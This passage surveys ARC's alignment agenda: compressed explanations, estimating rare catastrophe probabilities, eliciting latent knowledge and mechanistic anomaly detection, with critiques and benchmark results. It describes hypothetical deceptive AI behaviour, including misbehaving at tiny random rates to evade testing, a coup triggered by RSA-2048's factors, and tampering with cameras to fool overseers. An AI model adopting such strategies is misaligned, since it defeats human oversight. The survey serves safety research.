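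Aaronson suggests a possible counterexample from cryptography. Let $N$ be the product of two large primes $p$ and $q$, let $x$ be an enormous whole number, and let the "model" be the remainder of $b^x$ on division by $N$, for some fixed $b$. The questions ask for the remainder of $c^x$ for other numbers $c$, which is easy to compute for anyone who knows $x$. A short digest exists because the answers depend only on the remainder of $x$ on division by $(p-1)(q-1)$. For instance, if $N = 3 \times 11 = 33$ and $x = 1{,}234{,}567$, then the remainder of $x$ on division by $2 \times 10 = 20$ is 7, so $2^x$ leaves the same remainder as $2^7 = 128$, which is 29. But when $p$ and $q$ are large and secret, nobody knows how to compute this digest, or any other that works, without factoring $N$.

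Gradient descent doesn't look much like this calculation, so the example may not matter for neural networks. But the example does suggest that ARC can't expect every training process to have a short and useful record, and will have to rely on something about how networks learn.

Matolcsi points out that, in practice, a company may only be fine-tuning a base model it built years earlier when ARC brings it the finished method. ARC would then have missed the stage when most of the model's structure formed. As he understood ARC's position, this could make the plan fail, and ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

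### Explanations as compressed descriptions

ARC's best guess is that the notes should take the form of compression. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, while a string of a million random bits has a complexity of about a million bits. But a random string has no structure worth explaining, so Kolmogorov complexity isn't quite the right measure.

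Sophistication is a better measure. It is roughly the length of the shortest program that describes a set in which the string is a typical member. If someone generates 500,000 random bits and writes each of them twice, the resulting string has a Kolmogorov complexity of about 500,000. Its sophistication is tiny, because "every bit appears twice" describes all of its structure and the rest is random. For a network, the corresponding program would describe the structured random process that might have produced the trained weights.

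Neither quantity is computable, because there is no limit on how long the programs may run. Even with a limit, the shortest program may be useless. AlphaZero is a neural network that learned board games by playing against itself, without any human games. A short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed describes it completely. But running this program means repeating the whole training, and the program doesn't directly show how the network chooses its moves. The Alignment Research Center suggests that the advice might instead be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before.

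A description of how someone could produce the weights is quite similar to a record of how training produced them, so compression and watching training may turn out to be the same idea. ARC says that the connection isn't fully understood and that many of its ideas in this part of the agenda are half-baked.

### Matolcsi's objections

Matolcsi left ARC because he had become very sceptical of the agenda. He gives its full version almost no chance of working, though he thinks some useful empirical technique might come out of it. ARC supported him in writing up his criticisms, and its *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* recommends them to readers. Many of the problems were easy to notice. In *David Matolcsi's Shortform*, he recalls that when he described the research to outsiders, within minutes they usually reached questions he couldn't answer, such as what sort of mathematical object an explanation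 is.

Matolcsi's greatest worry is about facts that have no explanation inside the network. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training data did. The full reason involves American history, which nobody expects to find in the weights, so an explanation has to accept the pairing as a brute fact. But it must not accept "the model behaves nicely when asked to" in the same way, since a deceptive model would also fit that description. ARC needs a rule that distinguishes these cases, and Matolcsi didn't think it had one.

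When Matolcsi was at ARC, the plan was to use a loss function to determine what to explain. An algorithm would have a fixed budget, perhaps some percentage of the compute used in training, and would explain the most important and most easily explained behaviour first. Matolcsi thinks this could easily go wrong. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity connects the two. An explanation that derived both from gravity would be better by most standards. But an algorithm rewarded for finding such connections might use its whole budget rediscovering physics that the model hasn't learned, and never reach the part of the model that matters for safety.

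An explanation is especially likely to leave out a hidden plan, because a model that behaves well throughout training gets the same loss whether or not its reasons are strategic. In the comments, a defender of ARC's approach replied that gradient descent already solves a similar problem. By lowering the loss, it finds a good balance between memorising facts and deriving them from general rules, though nobody specifies which facts to memorise. A suitable loss for explanations might work the same way, so that they treat as brute facts only what the network had also memorised. The sceptical answer was that gradient descent only has to find whatever improves performance, whereas an explanation has to include the scheming, which doesn't improve performance, and leave out countless other things that don't improve it either.

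Matolcsi has a similar worry about explanations that refer to goals. People expect to find food in a shop because competent employees are responsible for stocking the shelves, and there is hardly any other concise way to explain it. But if the explanation for a security camera showing a diamond in a vault is that a competent AI system wants the camera to show one, it is equally true whether the system guards the diamond or tampers with the camera. Banning such explanations altogether would be impractical, because the system may hire people or build other AI systems, and Matolcsi never learned which ones ARC would allow.

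A commenter on the Alignment Research Center's bird's-eye view of its research considered heuristic arguments a highly useful direction, but objected more generally that ARC's entire plan rests on them, with only rather vague arguments for giving them this role. ARC has since proved results about wide random networks, which partly answer the objection. It still has no comparable result for trained networks, where it would need to find explanations, and it can't yet explain even the 432-parameter network in AlgZoo to its own standard.

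### ARC's replies

One ARC researcher replied that Matolcsi's main objection to trying to explain everything was that the goal is incredibly daunting, and basically agreed that it is. The researcher thought the best reason to continue was that a formal framework for heuristic arguments that convincingly applies to neural networks would probably be useful for something. Matolcsi answered that even this more limited aim would require dealing with brute facts about the data. After thinking it over, the researcher agreed that no realistic alignment application could avoid the problem.

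A bolder reply came in 2026 from someone who had just returned to ARC, almost certainly Christiano. He wrote that ARC no longer accepts brute facts about pure computation, only about data from the outside world. In 2025 it might have treated "a queen is worth nine pawns" as something a chess network had simply learned. Now it expects an estimator to work out, from the rules and the networks' weights, how much losing a queen reduces a particular network's chance of beating a particular opponent, and to do so more accurately than playing out games with the same compute.

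He proposes preferring simple facts among those. That "Obama" follows "Barack" is very simple to describe, but "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, because stating it precisely requires describing the model. A learning algorithm that favours simple hypotheses about the data would therefore adopt the first and not the second, and would have to derive the model's good behaviour from simpler facts. An explanation could handle outside tools in the same way, by including learned facts such as "the calculator gives correct answers".

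He also thinks ARC no longer needs to divide a budget between behaviours. A network with a trillion parameters would get one explanation of about the same size, covering all the structure that training put there. The estimator would handle the endless unstructured details, and could work out more of them with more compute. There is still a choice about which facts to learn about the data, but he expects that learning enough to predict the loss would include anything the model could have learned.

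This answer to Matolcsi's question about what to leave out makes the task much larger, as the reply acknowledges. The reply presents that as an advantage, because the new claims are less ambiguous and ARC should find out sooner if they are wrong. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says that if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant probability that it will know within 6 to 12 months. He is also prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training itself.

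The hidden plan is still a problem, though. The single explanation is supposed to let an estimator answer typical questions about the network, but the 2026 reply allows that a very specific question may need extra advice roughly as long as the question itself. One such question is whether a model would seize power under some unusual combination of circumstances. An explanation could be good enough for nearly all random questions and still lack the structure that determines the answer to this one.

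## Estimating the probability of rare catastrophes

Judging how likely a model is to seize power under some unusual combination of circumstances requires estimating a very small probability. ARC calls the general problem low probability estimation. The task is to estimate how often a model's output has a given yes-or-no property, over a formally specified distribution of inputs, when the property is too rare to appear in samples.

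### A detector, a search and a training loop

Neyman and colleagues describe the training scheme that these estimates are meant to serve. Let $M(x)$ be the model's output on input $x$, and let $C$ be a catastrophe detector, which returns 1 if an output looks catastrophic and 0 if it doesn't. One process adjusts a distribution $D$ over inputs to raise

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\big[C(M(x)) = 1\big],$$

while training adjusts the weights of $M$ to lower it. In Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024), $M$ is an engineering assistant, and a catastrophe is something that must never happen even once, such as $M$ suggesting an action that creates a doomsday device. A self-driving car hitting a pedestrian is bad but doesn't count.

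Ordinary adversarial training is similar, except that a "red team" searches for individual inputs that make the model misbehave. With a perfect search this would be enough, because no distribution can give a higher probability of misbehavior than the single worst input. Distributions are useful because real searches are imperfect, and a red team that can't write down the exact dangerous input may still be able to describe a broad set of inputs that includes it. ARC also suggests treating the red team's procedure as $D$ and estimating the probability that it produces an input that causes misbehavior, even if it never has.

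The default detector is a weaker AI system that people trust. It gets more time than $M$, can question $M$ about each part of a proposal, can run its own experiments, and flags whatever it doesn't understand. ARC assumes that running it on every output after deployment would take too many resources. Blocking an output could also be catastrophic in an emergency with no safe fallback.

An $M$ that is much smarter than the detector may be able to fool it, but the detector doesn't have to be reliable. If it has even a one-in-a-million chance of recognising each catastrophe, a dangerous model still gets a higher score than a harmless one, provided someone can estimate such small probabilities. The scheme fails if there are catastrophes the detector has no chance of recognising and $M$ can identify them. It also fails if harmless outputs trigger false alarms more often than a deceptive model makes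 a detectable mistake. ARC has not made better detectors a priority, because it thinks the estimation is more likely to fail. Its plan for improving them is to notice when an output looks safe for an unusual reason.

### What sampling misses

Suppose a developer runs $M$ and $C$ on 10,000 random inputs and finds no catastrophes. This would happen 90% of the time if the true rate were 1 in 100,000, and almost always if it were 1 in a trillion, so the test hardly distinguishes the two rates. Measuring a small probability $p$ to within about 10% takes roughly $100/p$ runs, or $10^{14}$ runs for a rate of 1 in a trillion.

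Differences between very small catastrophe rates matter because models handle far more inputs in deployment than in testing. At a billion queries a day, a rate of 1 in 100,000 means 10,000 catastrophes a day, while 1 in a trillion means about one every three years. A deceptive model could exploit the gap between testing and deployment without recognising tests, by misbehaving at random with a small fixed probability. With a probability of $10^{-11}$, it would have about a 1% chance of misbehaving in a billion runs during training, but would misbehave about ten times in a trillion runs after deployment.

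ARC argues that rough estimates would be good enough to catch most deceptive models. Even a model that is extremely good at recognising tests will occasionally mistake one for a real opportunity, perhaps once in ten billion tests. A harmless model would have to produce a catastrophic plan by accident, and such plans are complicated, so it should do so far less often. An estimate that was wrong by a factor of 1,000 could still be enough to distinguish the two models.

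### Multiplying small probabilities

Neyman and colleagues give a simple example of how structure can help. Suppose that, by looking inside $C$, someone finds that it returns 1 only when three conditions all hold, and that the structure of $M$ and $D$ makes the conditions independent. If each holds with probability one in a million, the probability of catastrophe is

$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}.$$

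Finding this by direct sampling would take about $10^{18}$ runs. Estimating the three probabilities separately would take about a million runs each, or 3 million in all. These figures are only rough orders of magnitude, since a million runs will often miss a one-in-a-million event. Estimating the product to within about 20% would take a few hundred million runs, still a negligible fraction of $10^{18}$.

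The estimate depends heavily on the three conditions being independent. Suppose one input in a billion has a feature that makes all three hold at once. The true probability is then at least $10^{-9}$, a billion times the estimate. But the feature raises the frequency of each condition by only 0.1%, so measuring the conditions separately would never reveal it, and someone has to find the connection in the network.

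### Wu and Hilton's experiments

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several estimators on small transformers with one, two and four layers. These models take a string of tokens, which are words or parts of words, score each of 48,262 possible next tokens, and output the one with the highest score. The researchers used the output of one particular target token as a stand-in for a catastrophe.

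They tested eight input distributions, including random Spanish tokens and random Python code ending in a colon. For each one, they chose up to 256 targets with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They had measured these probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. The estimators were limited to about 65,000 runs, in which plain sampling would almost always find nothing.

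Two of the estimators use importance sampling. They draw inputs from a distribution $q$ that makes the target $t$ more common than under the original distribution $p$, and correct for the change by weighting each result:

$$\Pr_{x \sim p}[M(x) = t] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x) = t]\right].$$

For example, suppose a model outputs $t$ exactly when the last two input tokens are both "zebra", and each is "zebra" with probability 1 in 10,000. The true probability of $t$ is $10^{-8}$. If $q$ raises the probability of "zebra" to $1/2$ in both positions, a quarter of the samples produce $t$, and each of those has weight $(10^{-4}/0.5)^2 = 4 \times 10^{-8}$. The average over all samples is $10^{-8}$, which matches the true probability, and a few hundred runs are enough to estimate it to within about 10%.

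The difficulty is discovering that "zebra" matters. The token-by-token method calculates how much each token in each position raises the target's score on average, then samples the helpful tokens more often. It misses effects that depend on combinations of tokens, such as when the model outputs $t$ only if the last two tokens are the same. The random-walk method changes one token at a time and mostly visits whole inputs that give the target a high score. Wu and Hilton adapted its steps from an algorithm for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards.

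The other two estimators extrapolate from the network's internal values, called activations, and don't have to find any input that produces $t$. The simpler one fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) applies the presumption of independence to the activations just before the output. It splits each of about 65,000 activations into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part to make 4.3 billion synthetic activations. The estimate is the share of these that would produce $t$. Recombining the parts helps most when both contribute equally to the target, and doesn't help if only one matters.

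The researchers scored an estimate $\hat p$ of a true probability $p$ by the loss $p/\hat p - \ln(p/\hat p) - 1$. The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. An estimate of 0 would have an infinite loss, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula they fitted to the known probabilities.

| Average loss (lower is better) | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
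|---|---|---|---|
| Same best-fitting number for every target | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal fit to the score gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Token-by-token importance sampling | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Random-walk importance sampling | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both importance-sampling methods beat QLD, the method that ARC's ideas inspired. QLD improved with more samples but levelled off before it caught up, so the independence assumption itself must be causing errors. Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, calls this a negative result for ARC's agenda, though not a conclusive one. ARC's later cumulant method beat sampling on rare events, but only in random networks.

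Wu and Hilton are still interested in extrapolating from activations, because importance sampling has to find inputs that trigger the event. Training a model to lower an importance sampling estimate is therefore essentially ordinary adversarial training, and it can miss the same failures. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen hash, but treating the output as random immediately gives the right probability of that hash, about 1 in $2^{256}$.

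This is a good argument that an estimator can succeed where a search fails, but QLD wouldn't necessarily handle a hidden trigger any better. If a neuron stays at 0 on every ordinary input and becomes active only when the trigger appears, samples contain no variation in that neuron to extrapolate from. The Alignment Research Center has the same concern about methods that learn a network's important features from samples. It proposes calculating each layer's features from those of the previous layer, but doesn't know how to make this keep features that matter only in catastrophes, such as a "lethality" feature that might be almost useless for describing typical behaviour.

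ARC also thinks it is wrong to describe activations with any probability distribution. Suppose a function on a trillion inputs is equally likely to be 0 everywhere or to be 1 on exactly one input, and nobody can feasibly tell which. A sensible estimate of its average is 1 in 2 trillion. If a distribution contains only activations that real inputs could produce, it will give an estimate of 0 unless it includes the special input, which nobody can feasibly find. If it also contains impossible combinations of activations, a network that checks its own calculations will seem to fail checks that it always passes. ARC suggests tracking summary statistics such as means and covariances, without requiring that any distribution has them.

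### Newer methods and larger models

Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that Wu and Hilton's adjustment for estimates of zero uses the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. They instead scored the unadjusted estimates with a loss that stays finite at 0. For the rarest targets, the importance-sampling methods often found no triggering input and returned 0.

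Their own method approaches the rare event in stages. It starts with a population of activations, discards those furthest from producing the target, copies the survivors, moves the copies to other plausible activations, and repeats. If each stage keeps a tenth of the population, nine stages reach an event with probability $10^{-9}$. When scored with a loss that penalises overestimates and underestimates about equally, the method beat QLD and both importance-sampling methods on the one-layer and four-layer models, and tied with QLD on the two-layer model.

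QLD did better with a loss that penalises underestimates much more heavily than overestimates, because it tends to estimate too high. Underestimating a catastrophe is usually the worse mistake. But QLD overestimates the rarest events most, which would make it harder to tell a deceptive model from a harmless one. The new method also relies on a distribution fitted to ordinary activations, so it has the same weakness with neurons that never vary in the samples. The comparison is least certain for the rarest targets, since an event with probability 1 in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

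The method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) has a model answer each query in a test set repeatedly to estimate the probability that the query produces a harmful behaviour. The highest of these probabilities tends to rise as the number of queries grows, and the method uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to predict how high it will be at the scale of deployment. Developers could also track this maximum during deployment as a warning signal. The forecasts depend on future queries resembling past ones.

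*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, by Angell, Singhal and colleagues, studies rare harmful answers to a single query. According to Parulekar and Liu, its method alters the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then corrects for this with importance sampling, which needs far fewer runs than plain sampling. Both approaches could help developers measure ordinary failure rates, but neither would detect a model that misbehaves only in response to something no test query contains.

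### Triggers nobody can produce

RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, the product of two primes that nobody is known to have found. Matolcsi recalls an old example of Christiano's in which a model behaves well until it sees the two factors and then launches a coup. The model can easily check the factors by multiplying them. Since no tester can supply them today, seeing them would be strong evidence that training ended long ago.

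If a red team used an input distribution that includes random pairs of primes of the right size, the trigger would add only about $10^{-610}$ to the estimated probability of catastrophe, because there are around $10^{610}$ such pairs. Even a harmless model might cause a catastrophe by accident more often than that. ARC's argument that deceptive models have noticeably higher rates of catastrophe therefore fails for this model, and training would put almost no pressure on it to drop the plan.

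The Alignment Research Center (ARC) acknowledges the problem and hopes to solve it by understanding the input distribution "as well as the AI system" does. If the model predicts that it will one day see the factors, the estimate should account for that prediction. In principle, the estimator wouldn't need the factors, which are fixed but unknown, like an uncalculated digit of a square root. It could analyze the input defined as "the factors of RSA-2048", which passes the model's check by definition. Someone still has to work out that this input matters, and ARC notes that a model might instead rely on some obscure prediction about society.

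ARC is hopeful because training must have had access to the relevant information. Suppose $M$ acts catastrophically whenever its input satisfies a logical formula with 100 random three-variable clauses. Counting the satisfying inputs may be infeasible, but treating the clauses as independent gives an estimate of $(7/8)^{100}$, about 1.6 in a million, which is right on average for random formulas. If training selected the formula because many inputs satisfy it, this estimate is far too low, but an estimator built by the "train and explain" approach could account for this selection.

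Matolcsi says that, despite trying hard during his year at ARC, he never understood what knowing "as well as the model" meant. If it means extracting the probability that a scheming model assigns to its trigger while it plans, the task is more or less the old problem of eliciting latent knowledge. He doesn't see how passing distributions through a network would help, since the information is in the one run where the model makes its plan. If it means knowing whatever correlations gradient descent has built into the weights, he can't say what the standard requires in a particular case. In 2025 he knew of no proposed solution for triggers like RSA-2048. An ARC researcher replying on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* listed small estimates being "lost in the noise" among the objections that worried him most, but said Christiano still expected to resolve it.

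### Which distribution, and how accurate an estimate?

Triggers that do occur in ordinary use have a related problem. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind all at once, and each property appears in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts. Assuming independence, the probability of all three is $8 \times 10^{-12}$. But if a prompt with one of these properties has an independent 10% chance of having each of the others, the true probability is $2 \times 10^{-6}$, which is 250,000 times higher. This correlation comes from the people who write prompts, so even a perfect analysis of the model might not reveal it.

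According to Matolcsi, ARC's answer is that an estimator only has to account for correlations the model itself has learned. He finds this reasonable for catching deception, but it means giving up on predicting most accidental misbehaviour, since a model usually hasn't learned how often something will trigger such behaviour.

One way to avoid depending on unknown facts about the world is to generate the inputs with another neural network, so that $D$ becomes a purely mathematical object. In the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, an ARC researcher was sceptical of this, because the generator was trained on real data and the estimator would then have to explain the generator too. The researcher also considered limiting low probability estimation to formally defined inputs and catastrophes, but didn't find that application especially compelling.

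Matolcsi expects $D$ to be very hard to construct, even when it only has to serve as a training signal. The search has to describe a complicated distribution in which every input looks realistic, and predict that the model might misbehave on it without being able to identify a single input where it would.

Matolcsi's greatest doubt is whether such estimates are possible. One example is the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random English words as a prompt, writes at least 100 words and ends by saying that it wants to kill the user. There are countless unlikely routes to that ending, and he sees no way to add up their probabilities. If the model can search the web, the probability also depends on what it finds. Wu and Hilton studied only single-token outputs, and they accept that the behaviours people worry about probably involve long stretches of text or interaction with the outside world.

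ARC replies that it doesn't need precise answers to such questions, only estimates good enough to notice a model that sometimes decides to cause a catastrophe. But wrongly assuming that events are independent can cause errors too large for this reply to be convincing. Suppose the model waiting for the factors of RSA-2048 runs 20 different checks to make sure that nobody is tricking it, and an estimator gives each check a 1% chance of passing. Treating the checks as independent gives a probability of $10^{-40}$ that they all pass. If a real factorisation would make them all pass together, and the estimator would give a probability of 1% after accounting for this, the first estimate is too low by 38 orders of magnitude. An explanation that included the common cause would correct the error, so ARC's reply works only if training the estimator alongside the model reliably finds such explanations.

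## Detecting when a model does well for the wrong reasons

Estimating how often a model's outputs look catastrophic is useful only if catastrophes look different from successes. A model that can influence what people see might make the two look the same. ARC was working on this problem before it turned to average outputs and rare events. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to make a model report facts that it must have worked out but that no sensor shows.

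### The diamond and the camera

In one example, a system operates the machinery of a vault to protect a diamond. Part of the system, called the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show if a plan is carried out. In one version, the system picks plans by how much people like the predicted video. One plan might let a thief take the diamond while a screen in front of the camera shows a picture of it.

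The predictor had to compute that the screen would be there in order to predict that video correctly, so the information is somewhere in its calculations, but it is hard to extract. ARC wants to train a "reporter", an extra output attached to the predictor, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Adding more cameras would help only until the system found a plan that fooled all of them.

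People can supply reliable answers only for simple cases, such as when a weak AI system runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. At least two kinds of reporter would answer correctly in all of these cases. The direct translator reads the predictor's representation of the situation and puts it into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator looks up where the diamond is. The human simulator looks only at the plan and the videos, and infers what a person would conclude from them.

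| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No |
| A thief takes it and the camera still shows it | No | Yes |

The training data contains only cases like the first two, so both reporters get a perfect score and nobody knows which one gradient descent would find. If the labelers make any mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it makes the same mistakes.

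### A penalty that picks the wrong reporter

One proposal for getting better labels is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then say what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred weaknesses that a human could think of, and the operator exploits the ninth. An observer who doesn't consider the ninth will be fooled, so a reporter that simulates this observer will give wrong answers in training. But the reporter could instead simulate a person who checks all hundred. That reporter would match the operator's labels and still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows.

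Christiano and colleagues therefore also look for ways to favour the translator based on how it works. Penalising complexity isn't enough, because translation becomes more complicated the further the predictor's concepts are from human ones, while simulating a human stays about equally hard.

A more promising proposal uses the order of the predictor's calculations. The predictor works out the theft first and the final video last. The translator needs only the first part, but the human simulator needs the video. The builder penalises each reporter for the total computation behind the values it reads. A second penalty on the reporter's own computation stops it from reading only the earliest values and redoing the predictor's work.

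The breaker's counterexample is a robber who tampers with the camera first and takes the diamond only if nobody will be able to tell. Once the predictor has computed that the tampering will happen, it can infer that people will believe the diamond is safe, even before it has computed whether the robber will take it. A dishonest reporter could answer "safe" as soon as it can show either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. It can often stop earlier than an honest reporter, which has to show that the diamond is actually safe. If this shortcut ever saves computation in training, the penalty favours the dishonest reporter, which will then answer "safe" during a real theft.

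Christiano put the chance that the worst-case problem has a solution at perhaps 50%. The Alignment Research Center held a contest for new proposals, and one strategy in its *ELK prize results* compares two situations with identical videos, one where the diamond is safe and one where someone has hacked the camera. The human simulator has to give the same answers in both, so training could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could also earn this reward by changing its answer to some unimportant question.

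### Checking whether the usual explanation applies

Over the following year ARC moved almost entirely to an approach that doesn't need a reporter. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes the plan, which has four steps:

1. Collect trusted situations in which the predicted video shows the diamond and the diamond really is there.
2. Find an explanation $\pi$, based on the predictor's weights and the kind of inputs it receives, of why its videos so often show a diamond.
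3. Take a new plan whose predicted video also shows the diamond, and ask how much of this result $\pi$ accounts for.
4. If $\pi$ doesn't account for it, treat the plan as an anomaly and don't carry it out.

The explanation has to describe how the predictor works. "It shows a diamond because we trained it to match reality" is true, but it is also true when someone has tampered with the camera, because the predicted video is still correct.

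Suppose the predictor simulates physics. In the trusted cases, the explanation $\pi$ is that the diamond's atoms stay in a stable arrangement and reflect light into the camera, so the picture stays the same. When a thief puts a screen in front of the camera, the predicted video still shows a diamond, but light from the diamond no longer reaches the lens. The picture would be the same whether or not the diamond stayed, so $\pi$ doesn't account for it and the method rejects the plan.

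A thief who swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video fails the same test, since the picture stays the same only because the thief copied the diamond's appearance. Even an atom-for-atom copy would fail. The usual explanation is that the arrangement of atoms survives small disturbances, but here it happened to be unchanged after a huge one.

Nobody has to find the concept "tampering" in the weights for this to work. The method also differs from ordinary outlier detection, which looks for unusual inputs. A model can handle a strange input in the normal way and a familiar one in a strange way. In general, if $f(x)$ measures some property of the model's output, ARC asks how much of the difference

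$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[f(x)]$$

comes from the mechanisms that make $f$ vary on the trusted data $D$, where $x^*$ is the new input.

Deceptive alignment could also show up as an anomaly. In training, a deceptive model's answers vary because its beliefs about the world vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. If it later gives false answers to help a rebellion, its answers change because its strategy has changed. People could then shut the model down and retrain it on that case, unless shutting it down would itself be disastrous.

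### Which causes count as normal?

An explanation of the trusted data may include tampering, because even carefully chosen data has a small chance of containing it. ARC handles this with a cautious rule, which the invented numbers below illustrate.

| Why the diamond appears on camera | Share of trusted cases |
|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 90% |
| A lock stops the thief | 9.94% |
| A dog scares the thief away | 0.05% |
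| Someone tampers with the camera | 0.01% |

The developers don't know which reasons are bad, but they are confident that the bad ones together make up less than some small share $\varepsilon$, here 0.1%. Any set of reasons that covers at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the cases is "plausibly good". For a new input, the rule finds the plausibly good set that explains it least:

$$\min_{S \,:\, \sum_{k \in S} p_k \,\ge\, 1-\varepsilon} \big(\text{fraction of the result that } S \text{ explains}\big),$$

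where $p_k$ is the share of reason $k$. If the minimum is close to zero, the rule raises an alarm.

If the new case involves tampering, the set of all the other reasons covers 99.99% and doesn't explain the new case at all, so there is an alarm. If a lock stopped the thief, there is no alarm, because any set without the lock covers only about 90% and isn't plausibly good. But if the dog stopped the thief, there is an alarm, because the reasons without the dog cover 99.95%. Lowering $\varepsilon$ to 0.02% would prevent the alarm for the dog and still catch the tampering. No choice of $\varepsilon$ can separate tampering from a harmless reason that is just as rare.

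The rule also needs limits on what counts as a separate reason. If "a lock stops a thief at 3:07 on a Tuesday" counted as one, any case could be isolated and flagged.

The Alignment Research Center considers false alarms like the dog manageable, but expects much more serious ones when a system does something new. If the trusted data contains no attempted robberies, a clever defence against a real robber is also an abnormal reason for the diamond to appear on camera. The method might then flag the defence as readily as it would flag tampering.

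A possible repair uses two sensors, such as the camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. In the trusted data, their readings agree because both depend on the diamond being there. They agree for the same reason when a clever defence keeps the diamond in place, but for a different reason when a thief takes it and tampers with both sensors.

The repaired rule therefore looks for an explanation that accounts for each reading separately but for as little of the agreement between them as possible. When the AI system has defended the diamond, any such explanation has to rely on the diamond being safe, which also accounts for the agreement. When a thief has tampered with the camera and the plate, the explanation can include both changes but leave out the connection between them. The agreement is then unexplained, and the rule raises an alarm. ARC thought this looked plausible for simple methods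 such as cumulant propagation, but mostly set it aside until it had a better account of explanations.

### Early tests with fake measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets for testing whether detectors can tell real successes from fake ones. Each example has several measurements of whether a goal was met. In a trusted set of easy examples, the measurements are always correct. In a harder, untrusted set, some examples pass every measurement even though the goal wasn't met, and the detectors get no labels identifying these examples.

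One dataset turns the vault into short Python programs. Each program starts with a list containing a diamond. A "protector" and a "robber" then take turns changing things, and three checks test the list's shine, hardness and printed description. In a fake success, the robber might replace the diamond with an equally hard rock after other code has rigged the checks for shine and printed description.

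| Dataset | A fake success | Training examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | The diamond is gone but all checks pass | 25,000 | Four techniques beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | An AI system misleads an auditor about its profits | 3,825 | Three techniques beat the baselines but were far from perfect |
| Text properties | Edited text has the expected features because of a different instruction | 5,313 | Two techniques beat the baselines |
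| Function correctness | A wrong program passes all its tests | 113,560 | No technique improved much on the baselines |

The paper is inconsistent about how close the best diamond detectors came to one trained on the true answers. On the stories and text properties, the best technique learned from failed tampering. When the measurements disagree, someone may have tampered with only some of them, so the researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's internal values to recognise these cases, then used it to look for similar signs where every measurement was positive. The technique depends on failed attempts resembling successful ones, and a capable model might rarely fail.

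### EleutherAI's quirky models

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) reports later experiments by the non-profit research group EleutherAI. The researchers trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when the prompt contained "Alice" and to use a faulty rule when it contained "Bob". They fitted detectors to the models' internal activations on easy Alice questions, then tested whether the detectors could pick out the Bob cases among hard questions.

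In an earlier version, a detector could do well just by checking whether the prompt contained "Alice". The researchers therefore used 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names, and tested the detectors on names that weren't in the trusted data. On most datasets this made detection harder, often much harder.

They scored detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random Bob case as more suspicious than a random Alice case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The best detector averaged 0.936 on Mistral but only 0.791 on Llama, so it misranked about one pair in five on Llama. On Llama's non-arithmetic datasets, average scores were all below 0.8 and many were close to chance. No detector worked well for every model and task.

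The result most relevant to ARC comes from questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer, so only the reasoning differs. The best detector still scored 0.926 on these questions with Mistral. This is encouraging, although the detector may have picked up that the model recognised a Bob-like name, not that it used the faulty rule. The detector also had access to unlabelled test questions, including Bob cases. Developers could use this detector to improve their monitoring over time, but to stop a catastrophe they would have to recognise the first case. Johnston and colleagues think such methods may be good enough for low-stakes uses, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and better tests.

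Detectors that tried to use the model's mechanism did no better than simpler ones. Some of them used attribution patching, which estimates how much the output would change if someone altered a particular internal value. *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of these consistently beat detectors that use only the internal values themselves. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* reports that detection on Llama worked well mainly where the average internal states for Alice and Bob were far apart. Llama was somewhat less quirky than Mistral outside arithmetic, but the detectors also did badly on some datasets where Llama clearly behaved differently for Bob. EleutherAI found the results discouraging and gave the work a lower priority.

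These experiments don't test ARC's full proposal, because none of the detectors had an explanation of why the model performs well. *Heuristic Arguments*, a talk published by FAR.AI, explains that ordinary outlier detection may treat all directions in the internal values alike, even though some influence the model's behaviour much more than others. ARC hopes to find the features that cause the good performance, such as the product of three internal values, and look for outliers only in those. The experiments do make it less likely that existing interpretability tools can substitute for such an explanation.

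### Matolcsi's objections

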